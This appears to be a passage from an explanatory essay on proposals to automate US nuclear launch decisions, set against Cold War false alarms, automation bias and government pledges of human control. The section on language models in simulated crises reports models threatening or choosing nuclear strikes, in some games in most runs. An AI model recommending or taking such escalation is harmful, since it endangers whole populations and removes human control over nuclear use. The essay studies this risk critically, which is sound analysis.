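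The second alternative is preemption, in which the president attacks first once intelligence shows that an enemy is about to attack. Lowther and McGiffin call this "antithetical to American values", but perhaps better than the destruction of American society. The president would be acting on weaker evidence than a sensor warning, because the enemy would not yet have launched anything.

Better intelligence has uses beyond the first-strike policy to which Lowther and McGiffin tie it. O'Brien cites the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 American reconnaissance photographed it loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, so during the Cuban missile crisis American commanders planned an invasion without knowing that the photographs suggested the ship had delivered warheads. O'Brien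 supports using artificial intelligence to connect evidence like this. A president who learned of a danger sooner could disperse the leadership or negotiate, without having to strike first.

The third alternative is to field missiles near Russia and China, so that their leaders have as little time to respond to an attack as American leaders do. Lowther and McGiffin hope that shared danger would lead all sides to negotiate, as they say it did before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. That treaty had collapsed two weeks before their article appeared. They concede that the plan would fail if a single nuclear power, such as China, refused. Fielding the missiles would also give Russia and China the same reason to automate that Lowther and McGiffin give for the United States.

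The fourth remedy could be worse than the other three, even if those are all bad. Lowther and McGiffin do not claim otherwise, and write that every option "presents significant risk and uncertainty".

### What the machine would have to do

At present, leaders are supposed to detect an attack, decide on a response and then direct it. Lowther expects time pressure to change the order to "decide-detect-direct". The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack, and the machine would detect an attack and direct the chosen response.

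Lowther and McGiffin were less sure of the technology than their title suggests. The program AlphaGo Zero became the strongest player of the board game Go through repeated play, but they pointed out that nuclear war offers no such practice. They thought a general system that learns might be far harder to design than a narrow one. They also thought artificial intelligence was "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and choosing among planned options. They estimated that this help would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". A machine that took over the whole process would relieve it much more, but Lowther accepted that the technology was not yet ready.

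Even AI that only assists human decision-makers might not save them time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

O'Brien raises a different objection to the Go comparison. However complicated a game of Go becomes, the players can see where every stone is, whereas an enemy preparing for war has every incentive to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, the enemy may also attack the satellites and communication networks that supply the machine with data. Its designers could make it ignore strange or missing data, but O'Brien doubts that it would then solve the problem any better than people do.

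The lack of real examples makes this worse. Horowitz told Field that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks, since no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. Klare adds that war games cannot accurately predict how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis, which is a problem for any program that recommends a response.

Lowther replied that sceptics expect perfection from machines but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and fall into groupthink. He also expected the technology's limits to recede within one, five or ten years. That prediction has largely proved correct. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in 2026 that recent progress had made it technically believable that a state could automate nuclear launch. But a more capable program would still depend on sensors that an enemy can deceive or destroy, and there is no record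 of a real missile attack to test it on.

His point about people is sound but limited. The fair comparison is between the error rates of two whole systems. He argues that the United States has avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security rather than by relying on perfect individuals, and that artificial intelligence would need layers too. But he does not say in his article what those layers would be or how they would work within six minutes.

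### How the proposal differs from Perimeter

Lowther and McGiffin say their system "would differ significantly" from Perimeter because it would choose a response based on "its own assessment of the inbound threat". They understate the difference by describing Perimeter as an automated "dead man" switch and leaving out the officers in the protected command post. Field mentions those officers and also notes that the American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

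| | Perimeter, automated mode | Perimeter, automatic mode | The 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of attack | Nuclear explosions on national territory | Nuclear explosions on national territory | The machine's assessment of incoming weapons |
| Contact with the leadership | Lost | Lost | Possibly intact |
| What the leader does beforehand | Authorises retaliation | Switches the system on | Approves a set of responses |
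| Who selects the response | Nobody; the launch order goes to all the forces it can reach | Nobody; the launch order goes to all the forces it can reach | The machine |
| Who gives the final order | Officers | The machine | The machine |

The proposal combines automatic mode with launch on warning, in the terms used for Soviet command. Lowther and McGiffin describe no pause in which a leader could cancel the launch, though even the countdown version of Perimeter that the Soviet Union rejected included one.

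Some invented figures show what waiting for explosions is worth. Suppose that in a severe crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that sensors and software wrongly report an attack. A machine that launches on that report alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A second machine also requires its detectors to register nuclear explosions, which they do falsely in 1 crisis in 10,000, and requires a loss of contact with the leadership, which happens by accident in 1 crisis in 100. If these errors have nothing to do with one another, the chance of all three is

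1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion.

But the errors may have a common cause, like the terrorist bomb in Barrett's example. Suppose that 1 in 20 false attack reports comes from an intrusion into a shared network, and that the same intrusion also triggers the explosion detectors and cuts the link to the leadership. The chance of all three errors is at least 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000. That is 50,000 times higher than the multiplication gave, though still 20 times lower than for the machine that acts on the attack report alone. In general, the chance of two errors together is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*, and a shared fault can make the second error very likely once the first has happened.

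Extra conditions therefore protect best when they depend on different equipment and different kinds of evidence. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, lists avoiding "a single shared vulnerability" among the safeguards that nuclear states have developed. The same reasoning applies to Lowther's layers, since three programs that read the same satellite feed are not much safer than one.

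By acting before impact, the United States would give up the strongest available evidence that an attack is real, and time in which it might discover a false alarm. In return, it could use silo missiles, bombers and communication links that the attack would otherwise destroy. The value of this depends on whether submarines alone are enough for retaliation, and Lowther and McGiffin never show that they would be insufficient.

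Klare also warns that automated systems could trigger escalation in one another. If the United States, Russia and China all automate, one country's system may misread another's movements and order preparations for retaliation. A second system could then detect those preparations and order its own. Klare calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms can cause on stock markets. Lowther and McGiffin assume that Russia and China will press ahead with military artificial intelligence, but they do not discuss how an American system would interact with theirs.

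### After 2019

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was enthusiastic about military artificial intelligence but rejected an automated launch system. Klare reports that when Shanahan read that the United States might need one, his immediate answer was "No. We do not". Klare expects automation to arrive more gradually. People may keep the final authority to launch while machines assess the enemy's intentions and narrow the responses, partly through a new command network for conventional forces that the Pentagon planned to link to NC3.

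American policy later moved towards keeping people in charge. Former officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quote a commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop". In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that artificial intelligence must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, as the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out.

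Lowther and McGiffin published a second article, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever", on War on the Rocks on 28 March 2024. That October, Lowther and Cimbala (2024) listed hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks among the threats reshaping deterrence in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*. The worry about time has continued since the 2019 dispute, and in 2026 the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* described the time a human has to verify an alert and make a deliberate decision as shorter than at any point since the Cold War.

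Artificial intelligence could save some of that time without deciding whether to retaliate. A US general quoted in The War Zone's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* wants it to find the fastest and most secure route for sending a human decision-maker's order to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many channels an enemy had compromised.

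## Whether a machine can be trusted to recognise a nuclear attack

The 2019 proposal depends on a machine to assess incoming weapons. The usual objection is that sensors and software fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so a person has to judge the warning. The best evidence for this objection comes from Cold War false alarms, when computers reported attacks or generated orders and officers had to decide whether to believe them.

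### A faulty chip, June 1980

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig reconstructed the alarms from declassified memoranda and a report to the Senate. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) received data from every warning satellite and radar. It sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, and to the Pentagon's main and backup command centres. All three also received raw data from the sensors that watch for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare two displays.

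At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Then the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's display began showing missiles too, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

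The Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference of the command centres at 2:39. According to the Senate report, all the centres were convinced that the data were wrong, and by another account NORAD assessed the data as false at 2:40. The officer nevertheless raised the conference to a higher level at 2:49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC did not end its alert until 2:58. The error returned on 6 June, after NORAD restored the same computer configuration to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

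The cause was a 47-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message with a count of incoming missiles to check that the circuits worked. The chip inserted the digit 2 into the count at random, so the test messages themselves caused the false alarm.

A machine that launched on SAC's display alone would have started a nuclear war. But the officers did not do especially well either, giving a lot of weight to random numbers on a screen even though they had raw data showing no attack. Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for how long they took to end the alert, and notes that their checklists had no option for distrusting the display. A simple program that compared the display with the raw data would probably have rejected the alarm sooner. The independent sensor data protected the United States at least as much as human judgment did.

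### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer processing satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States, and several more a few minutes later. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the satellite command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. A commission reportedly found later that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

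According to Podvig, Petrov reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also had reason to doubt the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier and was known to produce false alarms.

In a post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's decision but doubts the popular claim that it prevented a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's centre and any decision to act, and the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command. Nobody would have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. In 2022 Podvig called it certain that someone higher up would have recognised the false alarm; by 2025 he called it likely. The later wording is safer, since nobody knows how those officers would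 have reacted if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig's argument that the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone's judgment that night.

Petrov's reasoning is still hard to automate because he relied on what he knew about politics, strategy and the machine's record, as well as on the satellite picture. A programmer could write a rule to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it with a small decapitation strike. Petrov's own judgment, though right in 1983, had the same weakness and would not be right about every attack.

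### An order that one division obeyed

In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent about thirty command centres an order that Yarynich described as an erroneous preliminary command. Only one division obeyed. Podvig explains in a note that Yarynich used the term differently. The order told the forces to go on combat alert but did not open the network for a launch order, so the incident was less dangerous than the term suggests.

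Officers at nearly every centre used good judgment here. But officers who disregard orders they find implausible might also disregard a genuine order, which is the other half of the always-never dilemma.

People can also cause false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without warning his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, which would have left them without the context an officer needs to correct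 a machine.

### Where automation does the most damage

Podvig's view that the last turn of the key matters little follows from cases like these. By that point detectors have registered nuclear explosions, whereas at the start of the chain there is only sensor data, and computers already do much of the processing. Podvig therefore worries most about how early warning is assessed in both Russia and the United States, and in Russia about the preliminary command as well. He argues that if the people at those points simply act on what the display shows, their presence may not matter.

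The danger of a false alarm depends on what a state does after a warning. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. In 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons, without specifying that the attack must be nuclear. Podvig thinks the basic Soviet procedure probably survives and that the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain. But if Russia moved to launch on warning, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would be much more dangerous, because Russia would no longer wait for explosions before launching.

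Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, discuss it alongside the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war. People were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the automation and were not effectively in control. Depp and Scharre also consider it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake and take over. The shootdowns show that a person's presence is not enough to prevent such errors, though they cannot show how often an officer would defer to a false nuclear warning.

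A more reliable warning system could make each false alarm more dangerous. It would raise fewer of them, but its operators would have less reason to doubt those that remained. Soviet operators knew that their warning systems often malfunctioned, and Podvig considers that knowledge one of the things that reduced the danger.

### Which uses the CNAS researchers accept

Michael Depp and Paul Scharre wrote their article as researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They see a role for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where they think it could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient. They also expect it to support intelligence analysis, as it already does with satellite images and drone video.

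They reject any dead hand, including a standing order to launch that relies on an algorithm. Existing American policy appears to prohibit one, but they want the government to say so explicitly. They also reject putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base, because sending out such a drone would not yet be a decision to strike, and the military has lost control of drones before. Like O'Brien, they favour a stronger second-strike capability as the answer to hypersonic missiles.

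The United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to confirm a missile attack. For the uses of AI they accept, Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. They also point out that the wording of an output matters. If a program detects a missile being fuelled, "fueling" describes what it found, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that an analyst might accept without looking further.

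A second algorithm would help less if both had learned from simulations built on the same assumptions, which is hard to avoid without data from real attacks. Developers have plenty of data on harmless events. In 1979 and 1980 American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about signals from their sensors, and none of the signals was an attack. A program could learn from such records to dismiss ordinary rocket launches, but nobody could measure how well it recognised a real attack.

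The rarity of attacks also makes alarms less trustworthy than a program's accuracy suggests. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that the centres assess 2,000 signals a year and a real attack comes once a century, so that 1 signal in 200,000 is an attack. A program catches every attack and mistakes only 1 harmless signal in 10,000 for one. Over the century it raises about 20 false alarms and 1 true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

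1 / (1 + 20), or about 5 percent.

Petrov reasoned in much the same way when he considered how unlikely an attack was before he considered the alarm. An attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so the same alarm is more credible then, but someone has to decide how much more.

### The case for faster detection

Lin (2025) searched for work on AI and nuclear weapons published since 2022 and found that, leaving aside writing by or about the US military, it was mostly negative. Two former American officials interviewed by ChinaTalk are more positive. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, suggests that AI could detect an attack sooner and combine intelligence faster, giving a president more time and information, and perhaps the option of riding out the attack. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, calls it "profoundly wrong" to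 demand no AI in NC3. He wants to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects it to be very useful for early warning.

The 1980 false alarms give some support to the argument that AI could give leaders more time by assessing warnings faster. Strategic Air Command's alert on 3 June lasted about half an hour, although the sensors had shown no attack from the start. A trusted program that compared the data could have ended it in seconds. The gain is smaller in a real attack, because the missile's flight time still limits how long leaders have to decide. Gaining more time would require detecting signs that appear before launch, such as fuelling, which are easier to misread. The argument supports using AI to inform leaders but gives no reason to let it act for them.

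### Language models in simulated crises

An AI system might also recommend a response. Several researchers have tested which actions large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, select in imaginary crises. The models receive a written description of the situation, so these tests do not measure whether they can recognise an attack from sensor data.

The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. It tested eight language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, in which a model advises a nuclear-armed state. The model chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening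 or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, gave each model every prompt five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

The models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons (under 2 percent of escalation responses), but they threatened to in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Their answers were also inconsistent, with all five agreeing on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Some of this variation comes from the test settings, which let a model's answers differ between runs. Some scenarios may also be close calls on which experts would disagree, but Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

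Two smaller studies produced much more nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was a final turn, and the side that was behind when it ended lost the game. It therefore tested desperation more than lack of time to think, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the scenarios. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) put nine models in a board game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs under every condition. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

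GPT-5.2 therefore looks restrained in one study and reckless in another. These results do not contradict each other, because the situations were very different, but they mean that passing a single test cannot show that a model is safe to advise on nuclear war. By December 2026 the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini had all released much more capable generations, so these figures do not describe current models. Greater capability might improve a model's analysis of a crisis but would not necessarily make it more cautious.

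### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly stated the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. The United States made a more specific commitment that year to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. France and Britain describe their own policy in similar words, quoted in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the narrower US-China affirmation of 16 November 2024, the two countries promised human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not mention the information behind that decision, so the affirmation does not clearly cover early warning.

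Jensen and colleagues report that by August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and China, had said in some form that people would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea had not. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call the progress since 2024 modest.

Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill in April 2023 to deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions.

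The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a common rule. The General Assembly's resolution, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*). All the nuclear weapon states abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. The United States voted against it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists Russia as another opponent. The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

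None of these promises defines human control. Depp and Scharre ask which actions count as "critical to informing" a president, whether an official could simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack, and whether anyone has to examine the raw data. In November 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* argued that existing initiatives did not adequately address the risks from AI that supports decisions. Outsiders could not easily check compliance because states keep the role of AI in their militaries secret.

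It is also unclear when the human decision has to happen. A Russian president who switched on the automatic mode that Khalin describes could say that a person had decided to use nuclear weapons, even if the launch came hours later and nobody alive had judged whether the attack was real.
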